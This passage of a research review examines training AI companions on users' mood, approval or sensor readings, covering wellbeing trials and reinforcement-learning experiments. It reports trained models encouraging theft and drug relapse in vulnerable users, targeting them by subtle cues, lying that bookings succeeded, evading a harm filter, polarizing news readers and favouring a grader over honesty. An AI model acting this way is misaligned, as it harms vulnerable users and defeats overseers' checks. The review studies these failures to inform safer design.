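The classification behind the 23.0% depends only on whether each trend points up or down, so the figure does not estimate how many people become addicted. A slight drift counts as much as a steep one, and people with cold models could fall into the same category. Four weekly answers are also few for estimating a trend, particularly when the last came just as access was ending. Because these problems affect both randomized groups, the difference between them is more informative than the total.

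### Personal problems and harmless subjects

In the first session, people rated emotional conversations 2.6 points more engaging and 3.9 points more likeable than political ones. After a month, however, those assigned to emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.11), so choosing topics by first-session ratings would have favored the one with the worse outcome.

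Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people who had only one conversation, which helps show whether the emotional conversations did harm or the political ones did good. Compared with the one-conversation group, people who had talked about politics for a month had better emotional health, and those who had talked about their feelings had about the same. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may have taken time away from something better. However, they did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation and month-long trials. Participants came from the same pool, and the analysis adjusted for their initial health, but those who signed up for a month of daily sessions may still have differed from the others. The comparison is a reason to doubt that the emotional conversations were harmful, but it is not strong evidence that debating policy with a chatbot improves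 emotional health.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,302 British adults to talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The control group discussed their hobbies, and the others discussed problems with their health, career or relationships. Participants filled in ten wellbeing questionnaires before the conversation, immediately after it, and two to three weeks later.

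Right after the conversation, people who had asked for advice scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of wellbeing than people who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. The imagined companion would respond to such a drop by asking about gardening instead of the quarrel with the sister, although in this trial no clear difference remained a few weeks later. But the trial doesn't show that the companion would be withholding useful advice, because the people who got advice were no better off at the follow-up.

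At follow-up, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% in the hobby group. People who said they followed it reported larger gains in wellbeing, but the association was at least as strong for advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better soon afterwards. Most people acted on the chatbot's suggestions without an average improvement in wellbeing, much as the step-count messages got people walking with no clear effect on mood, although here the only evidence that people acted is their own reports.

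Giving the chatbot more information about the user helped a little. When GPT-4o had people's questionnaire answers and personal details, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, and wellbeing at follow-up was 0.05 higher. That only raised the advice group's wellbeing to the hobby group's level. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a model with memory of its user's earlier conversations had no effect on emotional or social health. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people received relationship advice from a chatbot over five days. How close they felt to it and how useful they found it changed mainly because they kept using it, and less because of personalization. A companion with access to a wristband would have different information about its user, which might be more valuable, but these results give no reason to expect a large benefit from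 information alone.

### How much people use a chatbot

In a four-week trial, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to have different types of conversation (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on the outcomes, which included loneliness, time with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

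People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Although the trial was randomized, this is only a between-person association, because the researchers did not randomize how much people used the chatbot beyond what the study required. Lonely people may well talk to it more. *Living with AI Companions* also links long-term AI companionship with lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people.

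Under either explanation, it is a problem to treat heavy use of a companion as a good sign. If use makes people lonelier, encouraging it does harm, and if loneliness makes people use the companion more, the unhappiest users will be counted as successes.

### Agreement that feels like support

Agreeing with users is an easy way to please them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what happens when a chatbot takes a user's side in a dispute. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight turns with a chatbot that either supported or disapproved of their actions.

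People who got supportive answers were 25% more convinced that they had been right (about 1.0 point on a seven-point scale) and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship (about 0.5 points on the same kind of scale). They also rated the answers as 9% better and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. When participants wrote messages to the other person in a dispute, 75% of those who had read critical responses apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

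These outcomes are intentions and messages collected in a single session. Nobody followed the participants to see whether they made up with anyone, or whether doing so improved their lives. An apology isn't always the best way to resolve a quarrel. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. The team had tried neutral answers, but people often took them as agreement.

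Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed two of these weaknesses. They followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks and included a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. Other participants had a sycophantic chatbot, a chatbot that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it every other day.

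People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and felt better after conversations, and they felt increasingly understood over the three weeks. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They spent about as much time with other people as before, so the chatbot seems to have changed how satisfying they found that time.

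Social satisfaction most likely fell because participants compared their friends with the chatbot. People normally feel better understood by friends than by software, but this gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. A statistical analysis attributed about 41% of the drop in social satisfaction to the narrower gap, although such analyses can't establish a cause as firmly as randomization can.

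This is the clearest case in these trials of a momentary gain followed by a later loss. The loss is small, and the researchers had registered the measure in advance as exploratory, so another team should replicate the result before anyone relies on its exact size. But a companion that chose its replies by how users felt right after them could not detect such a loss, because it appears later, when users are with friends, and the conversation has already been counted as a success.

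Users may also choose flattery when given a choice. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

### Trials that found a benefit

Other trials have been more favourable. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a companion every day for a week scored about 7.6 points lower on loneliness after a conversation than before it, from a starting average of 36.6. They underestimated how much the chatbot would help. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes the wider set of experiments, in which a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-focused assistant, and about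 as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard seemed to account for much of the benefit.

A drop in loneliness between the start and end of a conversation is a momentary reaction. It is still a benefit, and for someone who is alone it may be worth having even if it is gone the next day. Over the week, loneliness also fell gradually in the control group, which the researchers think may have been because the daily check-ins felt caring. A week-long decline in the companion group therefore can't all be credited to the companion.

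A longer trial had a different result. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, talk to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write a short journal entry each day. After two weeks, only the students who texted a person were significantly less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at around 9%.

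The human partners had some advantages besides being human. They had met the students briefly in person, and it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. They were also fellow first-year students, whom the students might see in a lecture the next morning and befriend. The chance of making a friend was probably the main attraction for the students, and better chatbot replies would not provide it.

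Both trials compared a chatbot with journaling or something similar, but the favourable one largely measured relief around each conversation, while the student trial measured loneliness after two weeks. The results therefore conflict less than they appear to, since a companion could easily relieve people's loneliness each evening without reducing it by the end of the month.

The best result for lasting wellbeing comes from a chatbot designed to improve it directly. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of Flourish, an app for American college students that combines conversations with exercises from wellbeing research. Its coach, Sunnie, is meant to get users to act rather than only discuss their feelings, and to bring them into contact with other people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes what appears to be the same trial, and reports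 that students given the app improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with those who were not.

Those students got no alternative programme, so some of the improvement may reflect attention and the expectation of getting help. Kirk et al. and Luettgau et al. nearly always compared one conversation with another, which removes these influences but also hides any benefit that all conversations share. A companion that improves wellbeing more than no programme could still be no better than a chat about hobbies.

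The chatbot's design probably matters as well. Both teams say their findings concern general-purpose models rather than systems built for therapy. Their participants also came from the general population, and people who are already fairly well have less room to improve than patients in a treatment trial. The results suggest that pleasant conversation alone isn't enough to improve wellbeing, but a month of using Llama can't show that no chatbot can help a depressed person.

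### From ratings to sensed wellbeing

None of these trials trained a companion to raise sensed wellbeing and then measured whether lasting wellbeing improved. DIAMANTE, whose algorithm learned from sensed step counts, came closest but reported no later depression scores.

Applying the chatbot trials to passive sensing requires treating the ratings that participants gave after each conversation as a substitute for what a voice or text classifier would have estimated. The researchers also fixed each chatbot's manner in advance, and it did not learn from anyone's reactions. The trials therefore show how warmth and agreement affect people, but not whether a companion trained on sensor data would become warm or agreeable.

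A companion app with many users could learn this even from inaccurate sensors, though data from a single user may not be enough. If mood varies between conversations with a standard deviation of about 20 points, the 2.5-point advantage of the warm models is about 0.13 standard deviations. A developer who asked people how they felt would need about 2,000 answers for an 80% chance of detecting it. By the earlier calculation, using a sensed estimate as weak as the best one in the Berlin study would raise that number about sixtyfold, to 120,000 conversations. An app with 100,000 daily users would have that many in a little over a day.

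Warmth could also raise a classifier's score more than it improves mood. People tend to match the tone of whoever they are talking to, so a cheerful voice could make users sound happier without making them any happier. Optimizing for the score would then push a companion even further toward cheerfulness. Training would also try far more than five settings, so it might find behaviours that raise the score much further than steering did. These trials can't predict how those behaviours would affect lasting wellbeing.

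A better choice of signal might avoid some of this. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that momentary discomfort can be part of a good life, as it is for an athlete in training, and argue that developers should judge systems by delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals. They say the difficulty is assigning credit, because if someone is happier in March, it is very hard to tell which of several hundred messages since January helped. A mood estimate arrives after every message, so training tends to optimize for that estimate even when everyone involved would prefer to optimize for the later outcome.

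## Training experiments in which user signals are the reward

Several research teams have trained language models on users' approval or emotions, usually with a second language model playing the user. Training reliably raised the approval or emotion scores, in some experiments partly through flattery, deception or encouragement of harmful habits. In other experiments, the researchers did not check whether real people would have been better off.

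Reinforcement learning turns a signal into behaviour by trial and repetition. A model writes several replies to the same message, something scores each reply, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that replies like the higher-scoring ones become more likely. Suppose a companion drafts four replies that would lead to mood scores of 4.8, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.6. The size of each adjustment depends on

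advantage = score − average score

The average is 5.1, so the last reply becomes more likely, the first two become less likely and the third stays about the same. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) applies this rule to emotion. A simulated user answers each draft, and the draft gets +1 for a positive answer, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a negative one. One reason for simulating users is that a real user could answer only one draft. The calculation uses only the score, so it treats a reply that cheers somebody up the same as one that only makes them sound cheerful.

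### Rewarding approval in therapy-style conversations

Most later work on this problem starts from the experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In the therapy-style conversations, another copy of Llama played a user who described an urge to drink, gamble, steal or hurt somebody, and rated the model's reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then retrained the model on both.

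At first, all the simulated users rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to provide it within a few rounds. One user was a pharmacist who wanted to sell medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing. In other conversations, the model had to book flights or hotels with a tool that always failed, and it learned to say the booking had gone through. Training had similar effects on Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of Llama.

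Few real people would reward a therapist for recommending theft, so the researchers also tried a mixed population in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that a model could win their approval by harmful means. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

The model could tell the two groups apart because each conversation began with notes on the user, supposedly from earlier sessions. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. To find out whether the model needed such an obvious hint, the researchers tried other cues, this time with half the users gameable.

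| What distinguished gameable users | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Clear differences in how they wrote, with no notes | To target them, faster than with the notes |
| Subtle differences in how they wrote | Little from one message, but it could target them after two |
| Nothing until they replied | Harmful answers in 75% of conversations with them and 20% with others |
| A liking for red things instead of blue ones, in the notes | To target them, faster than with hints of gullibility |

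The colour result is the most worrying for a companion because reviewers are unlikely to look for it. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing a user as gullible may have made the model more careful at first, whereas mentioning a favourite colour would not.

A simple calculation shows why information about users matters so much. Harmful encouragement raises a model's expected reward when

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss

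where p is the chance that the user is gameable, the gain is the extra approval from a gameable user, and the loss is the approval the model would lose with anyone else. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable and that some cue appears in 90% of them and in 10% of everyone else. A user with the cue then has only a 16% chance of being gameable, and encouragement pays only if the gain is more than five times the loss. If the cue appears in just 0.1% of everyone else, the chance rises to 95%. Better data about users would therefore let training aim harmful behaviour more precisely, even if the developer collected the data to be helpful.

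The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. In reply to a simulated restaurant owner who was three days clean of methamphetamine, it reasoned that a small dose would protect his job and help him feel worthy. A developer who checked a companion's reasoning for expressions of concern would have found many of them in this model's harmful responses.

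These experiments show what training does when some users can be gamed, but they don't measure how common such users are. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward bad advice, and they admit that parts of the set-up were unrealistic, such as the tool that never worked. They reply that a small minority of such users is enough to produce these effects. That is fair for a product with millions of users, since some will certainly reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear.

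### How the remedies fared

As one of two remedies, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and filter out harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written list of principles, a five-point harm score, and a version that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy-style conversations, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

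In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter did not catch this tactic, even though its input showed that the tool had failed and its instructions specifically described hiding errors as deceptive.

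Standard tests would not have caught the problem either. Scores on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity often barely changed after training, and when only 2% of users were gameable they didn't change at all. Adding safety examples improved the models' scores on these tests without making them much safer in the therapy-style conversations.

A more useful test is to give the model two users who differ only in a suspected cue and compare the answers. The researchers did this to illustrate the targeting, and the answers clearly differed. For a companion, a tester could keep the conversation the same and change the sleep record or the notes. But the tester has to guess which cue to change, and few would think to change a favourite colour.

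### Emotion scores as rewards

Later experiments have come closer to using mood itself as the reward. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, to talk to simulated users with emotional problems. The simulator updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply, and the final score was the reward. The model's average score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the scores of the best commercial models of the time. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%.

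This may be a success for emotional rewards, but the same language model played the users in training and in the test, so a habit that worked on this simulator without helping people would have raised both scores. Models that did not reason before replying tended to settle on stock reassurance such as "You're not alone" and still scored 61.7 or 68.3, depending on the training method, so the emotion score apparently rewarded generic comfort heavily.

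*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a broader reward that combined how upset the simulated user was with how willing they were to trust and engage with the model. In some scenarios, users pressed the model to give up a reasonable boundary, and the 15 models tested did worse on these than on offering support. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4, where zero means the user ended up where they started. It also improved results on two tests from other teams, which is better evidence than a gain on the training simulator alone.

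*EIBench* sensibly sets a realistic target for each scenario and stops raising the final score once the user reaches it, a design that a companion's developer could copy. When the model has to refuse a request, the target is for the user to be less frustrated and still willing to talk, rather than happy about the refusal. The model therefore gets no extra reward for the final result by giving in to make the user happier than the target.

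*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by several of the researchers who ran the month-long trial of warm and cold models, used ratings from real people. The team trained a Llama model on preferences that 1,500 people had given in 2023, then invited 530 of those people back to compare it with the original. Participants rated the version trained on their individual preferences 5.8 points higher out of 100. Automated graders also scored the trained models higher for sycophancy, by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and for trying to build a relationship, by 0.6 points.

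Those shifts are modest compared with advice on stealing medicine. The training was also mild, since it used a fixed set of old ratings and the model could not try new behaviour and learn from the response. But the shifts came from ordinary people's preferences, without any users designed to be gameable. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering update in 2025 suggests that commercial training can have the same effect.

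*PRISM-X* also tested how well simulated users stand in for real ones. GPT-4o played each participant and held its own conversations, and its overall ranking of the four models matched the participants' ranking. But it picked an individual participant's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulated and real users preferred sycophantic answers to a similar degree. The simulations are therefore better evidence of users' general preference for flattery than of what would help or harm a particular person.

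Kirk and colleagues also recorded two passive signals, which model participants spoke to first and how much they wrote to each. These signals matched participants' stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, not far above chance. A developer who used them to infer what people wanted would usually have picked a different model from the one participants said they preferred, though neither signal measures wellbeing.

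### Gaining reward by changing the user

In these experiments, the models mostly adapted to whatever their users already rewarded. A system can also make its users easier to please. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) demonstrated this with a simulated news service that recommended 30 political articles to each user and earned a reward for every click.

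Each simulated user had a fixed starting chance of clicking on left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. For a strongly left-wing user, the chances were 40%, 10% and 10%. Based on studies of social media, the researchers added a rule that users who see articles from the opposing side become more attached to their own.

The system learned a three-stage strategy. It first tried different articles to find a user's leanings. It then showed left-wing users mainly right-wing articles, even though these got few clicks, and finally switched to left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it could not polarize, it recommended what they liked.

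The middle stage could increase total clicks. The strongly left-wing user would click on an average of 0.8 of eight right-wing articles, compared with 3.2 of eight left-wing ones, so showing the right-wing articles loses 2.4 clicks. The system recovers those clicks over the remaining 22 recommendations if the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article rises from 40% to about 51%.

A much simpler strategy earned similar rewards by recommending articles at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. The learning system still learned the polarizing strategy each time the researchers retrained it. Developers therefore can't assume that training will find a harmless strategy just because one exists and works about as well.

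The simulation is very small, and the researchers built in the effect that the system exploited. It shows that a learning system can discover and use such an effect, but it does not measure how strong the effect is in real readers.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also explain why several proposed fixes for a related problem, in which an AI system tampers with its own reward function, do not carry over to recommenders. These fixes cut the link between the tampering and what the system observes, but a recommender has to observe how its users respond. Rewarding the system according to a model of what the user liked at the start could still work in principle. But the system would then keep recommending content based on the old preferences to someone who had developed a new interest on their own.

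Applied to mood, that fix would score a companion by how its user would have reacted before first using the companion. The companion would get no reward for making the user more dependent, but also none for helping the user become more resilient.

### Three ways to raise a mood score

None of these experiments used readings from a phone or wristband, so applying their results to a companion trained on such readings is an inference. That companion would be rewarded when the mood model's estimate rises, and it could raise the estimate by changing what the person feels, what the person expresses, or when the sensor is read.

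A companion could change a user's feelings in ways a developer would hope for, such as making a good suggestion for the evening, but also by offering reassurance that feels good for three hours without solving the problem. A companion that planned over weeks could, as the news service did, make its user more reliant on it because reliant users are easier to cheer up. The three-hour horizon would discourage such plans but would not prevent manipulation altogether, which appeared in Williams's experiments even though the conversations lasted only one or two turns.

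Changing expression is probably easier. The mood model scores the wording of the latest conversation, so a companion could raise the score by asking what went well today and steering away from what went badly. The user would sound more cheerful whether or not the day had improved. If the user learned that complaints got a flat response, the quarrel with the sister would disappear from the data without being any closer to resolved.

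A companion that can choose when to send its messages can also influence when the sensor is read. Suppose the sensor is read three hours after each message, and people's estimated mood is usually 0.4 points higher at nine in the evening than at noon, on a scale from 1 to 7. Messages sent at six in the evening will then appear to work 0.4 points better than messages sent at nine in the morning, regardless of their content. Warmth improved mood by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, or about 0.15 points on the 7-point scale, so the effect of timing could easily be larger. A developer could correct for this by randomly withholding some messages and comparing mood scores with and without a message at the same times of day.

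Sensor data could also supply the cues for targeting. Such data can help reveal who takes mental health medication, as Google's wearable model showed. If a certain kind of message tended to earn reward with users who sleep irregularly or use their phones late at night, a companion could learn to target them without anyone labeling them as vulnerable.

A sensed signal has some advantages over a thumbs-up. People can't easily change their heart rate to flatter a companion, and a reading taken three hours later may capture some of the harm that immediate approval misses. For example, a user who discovers at the airport that the companion never booked the flight will probably sound unhappy. But a later reading only helps if the harm appears quickly and moves the signal in the right direction. Methamphetamine might well make somebody more active and talkative for the next three hours, and a mood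 model could score that as an improvement.

### Learning what the grader wants

In the experiments so far, models learned behaviours that happened to score well. A model might instead learn to work out what the scoring system rewards and aim for that, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

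They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

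Beliefs about the grader therefore made a difference of 78 percentage points late in training, compared with 16 earlier. This shows that more training on a reward can make a model more responsive to the grader at the expense of the people the grader is supposed to represent. As Højmark and colleagues point out, such a model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good intentions. The result covers coding-type tasks and unfinished versions of one model, so it doesn't establish that a companion would start to reason about its mood model.

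### Rewarding later outcomes

Anderson and colleagues argue that AI companies should train at least one optional mode on delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress towards goals, rather than on immediate reactions. Users would pick a role for the assistant, such as a coach who challenges them, and could always overrule it. They report no experiment with this design.

They suggest three kinds of training signal to address the credit assignment problem. The easiest to obtain is a score for single replies, based on qualities that psychologists associate with wellbeing, for example whether a reply helps someone tolerate uncertainty about a new relationship instead of explaining it away. Researchers would first have to show that these qualities lead to better outcomes. The hardest is a comparison of whole conversations by their outcomes, which requires follow-up data on a great many people.

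The third kind, in between, is a model that predicts the eventual outcome from the conversation so far. The companion then earns the change in the prediction after each message. Suppose that the predicted outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100, starts at 50, rises to 58 after one message and falls to 54 after another, and that a questionnaire months later gives 52. The rewards are

(58 − 50) + (54 − 58) + (52 − 54) = 52 − 50 = 2

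The intermediate predictions cancel out, so the companion gains nothing by raising them temporarily. This works only if training waits for the questionnaire. Without the last term, the companion would earn 4 points for improving a prediction, and the prediction would become another proxy.

There is a little evidence on the credit problem over short periods. *EIBench* gave credit turn by turn within a conversation, and its trained model improved, but Williams and colleagues found training unstable when they tried to optimize over as many as ten steps. Neither result is much evidence about outcomes that take months.

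Sample size is another obstacle. A developer would need about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in a wellbeing questionnaire. If an app had a million users and all of them answered after six months, the developer could make about 80 such comparisons. That is plenty for choosing between finished versions of a companion but far too few for shaping individual messages, so delayed outcomes look more practical as a test before release than as a training reward.

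A companion can also game a delayed answer. One rewarded for progress towards goals could persuade people to set easier goals, and one rewarded for low regret could learn to convince them that nothing was their fault. Williams's gameable users, for example, might well report no regrets.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) use "alignment myopia" to mean training that focuses on immediate preferences and neglects later consequences. They call for objectives that cover several time horizons and specify whose welfare counts. Like Anderson and colleagues, they offer an argument rather than an experiment.

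Their most useful evidence comes from the history of recommender systems. Early systems optimized for clicks, and when the faults of clicks became obvious, many companies moved to "long-term value". They mostly measured this by whether people kept using the service, which people can do because they are hooked. The longer horizon did not help much because continued use was still the wrong measure. For an AI companion, the equivalent mistake would be to replace tonight's mood estimate with the number of users who are still subscribed next year.

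### Checks, combinations and alarms

A more modest remedy is to keep the sensor estimate but regularly check it against what people report. The app would ask users at random moments how they feel, and the developer would calculate the average difference between the estimate and the answers for each kind of message. If the estimate ran higher than the answers after jokes but not after questions, the companion would be getting too much reward for jokes.

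The questions have to come at random times so that the companion can't pick favourable moments, and they should come from a separate part of the app, because people may be polite to a companion that has just been kind to them. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.75 points, which fits the accuracy of the best Berlin model, about 1,800 answers would usually be enough to detect a 0.1-point difference in bias between two kinds of message. A popular app could easily collect that many. But if one kind of message inflated the estimate by a full point in only 2% of users, the average bias would be 0.02 points. The developer would need about 44,000 answers to detect it and still wouldn't know which users were affected.

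None of the training experiments above included such checks. The nearest evidence is about whether people would accept them. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated the acceptability of methods that ask for their views at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer things about them. Physiological data were among the least acceptable. Users' answers should stay out of the reward, though, because Williams's models were trained on what was essentially self-report and learned to exploit it.

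Developers could also combine several signals, so that a message gets its full reward only if it improves sleep, voice and self-reported mood. Anderson and colleagues similarly propose separate targets for support, truthfulness and the user's independence, with firm limits on manipulation. Combining signals helps if they fail in different ways. Tone of voice and choice of words fail in the same way, because a companion that gets people to sound cheerful will raise the scores for both.

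Williams's filter partly tests this idea, because a conversation had to please the user and a second model had to judge it harmless. The combination stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which was harder to spot and passed both tests. More signals would leave fewer such gaps, but training will tend to produce behaviour that exploits those that remain.

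The last option is to leave the signal out of the reward and use it only as an alarm. A worrying change in sleep or movement would prompt the companion to ask a question or suggest talking to someone. A weak signal may be good enough for this, as in screening. Anderson and colleagues propose watching for patterns such as worsening distress, lost sleep or constant requests for reassurance, and responding first by slowing the conversation down and naming the pattern. They don't report a test of this either.

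An alarm stays useful only if nobody trains the companion to avoid setting it off. Such training would be tempting because a version that sets off fewer alarms looks safer. The booking experiment suggests that the companion might then learn to suppress the alarm, for instance by discouraging its user from mentioning bad nights.

A developer could instead set a floor, such as a mood estimate of 4 out of 7. The companion would lose reward if the estimate fell below the floor but gain nothing from raising it above. This would remove the pressure to make contented people more cheerful, much as the realistic targets in *EIBench* do. However, the companion would still be rewarded for raising scores below the floor by whatever means worked, and the users below it would include many of the people easiest to exploit.

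## Products and platforms that have used behavioural or emotional signals

Companies have tried parts of this approach on real users, mostly with cruder signals than a wristband's, such as tone of voice, the words in status updates, comments and thumbs-up ratings. Facebook and OpenAI both found that by using a signal they had chosen, they were rewarding something they didn't want. The large AI companies that now accept wearable data say they don't train on it.

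### Assistants that read wearables and voices

In January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect Apple Health and similar apps, and Anthropic announced comparable connections for its assistant, Claude. OpenAI said it would not use ChatGPT Health conversations to train its foundation models, and Anthropic said it would not train on users' health data. Under those terms, an assistant can take a poor night's sleep into account when it answers, but it is not rewarded in training if the user sleeps better. Google's Gemini-based coach for Fitbit, which opened to some users in late 2025, goes a little further by planning exercise and sleep around the wearer's readings.

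Voice products come closer to the imagined companion. Hume AI, founded by the psychologist Alan Cowen in 2021, sells software that scores how people sound. Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API* describes the current version, which rates each short stretch of speech using up to 413 names for expressions and 190 for vocal qualities, including during live calls. Hume also sells a complete voice assistant, EVI, which gives developers full transcripts with timestamps and emotion data, according to Hume AI's *Empathic Voice Interface*. A developer could therefore look up how a user sounded after every reply, which is most of what a training procedure would need.

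Hume may train on these conversations unless the customer opts out, and the opt-out is off by default, according to Wyse's *Hume AI review*, a third-party guide for buyers of EVI. Hume does not train on files sent only for expression measurement. It has also described doing something like rewarding a model for the user's tone, which is different from just training on conversations.

### Hume's plan to optimize for happiness

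In *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?*, Cowen pointed out that developers often train the algorithms people encounter every day to increase measures such as time spent in an app. He proposed training them to improve wellbeing instead, so that a social media feed would treat anger as a sign that something was wrong rather than as engagement.

*An initiative to steer the future of AI*, from Hume's nonprofit partner, the Hume Initiative, warns against crude methods such as showing people funny videos and hiding bad news. It also warns that emotion-reading algorithms could reinforce unhealthy temptations when people are most vulnerable to them. Something close to this happened when Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated users.

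In a December 2023 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Hume CEO Alan Cowen on Creating Emotionally Aware AI*, Cowen distinguished happiness in the moment from satisfaction with life, and said of both that "you measure it the best you can and then you optimize for it". His method used people's reactions on video as reinforcement for a language model. The reactions could come minutes or hours after a reply, or days later if someone used the product regularly.

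He also identified the weak point, which is that the gold standard would be data on whether a system improved people's lives over several years. His workaround was to train models on existing recordings of human interactions, so that they would learn before deployment how different actions tend to make people feel. The models would probably predict well, but, as with the sensor data, most of those recordings are of people whom no AI system was trying to cheer up.

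Cowen also said that an AI system should rank predicted wellbeing above every other objective, including the one its user gave it. He wanted this partly so that the system would refuse to hurt people. The ranking would also make prediction errors much more harmful, because a user who disagreed with the system about what was good for them would lose the most obvious way to correct it.

Hume AI advertised EVI to developers as learning from users' reactions and improving itself by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction. The claim appeared on an older product page, *Emotional intelligence for any application*, which gave no reward formula or results.

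Hume AI's *About* now describes the company as a data and evaluation layer for voice AI. Hume's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* proposes a reward based on human raters' judgments. The raters listen to a reply and assess, for example, whether its delivery suited the moment and whether it responded to what the user's voice conveyed. Hume wants to keep this reward separate from the one for completing a task, so that a model can't earn points for warmth by abandoning the task.

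Raters' scores are a different target from the user's happiness. A companion can't raise them by making a user dependent, unless the raters like replies that encourage dependence. But a rater who hears one soothing reply doesn't know whether the user slept that night or phoned their sister. Replacing the raters with software would add another problem. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* reports that automated judges agreed best with trained listeners on checkable matters such as pronunciation, and less well on subjective ones. Some seemed to infer emotion from the words instead of the voice.

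Cowen has since left Hume AI. In January 2026, eWeek reported that he and several engineers were joining Google DeepMind as part of a licensing agreement (*Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI*).

### What Hume has published on outcomes

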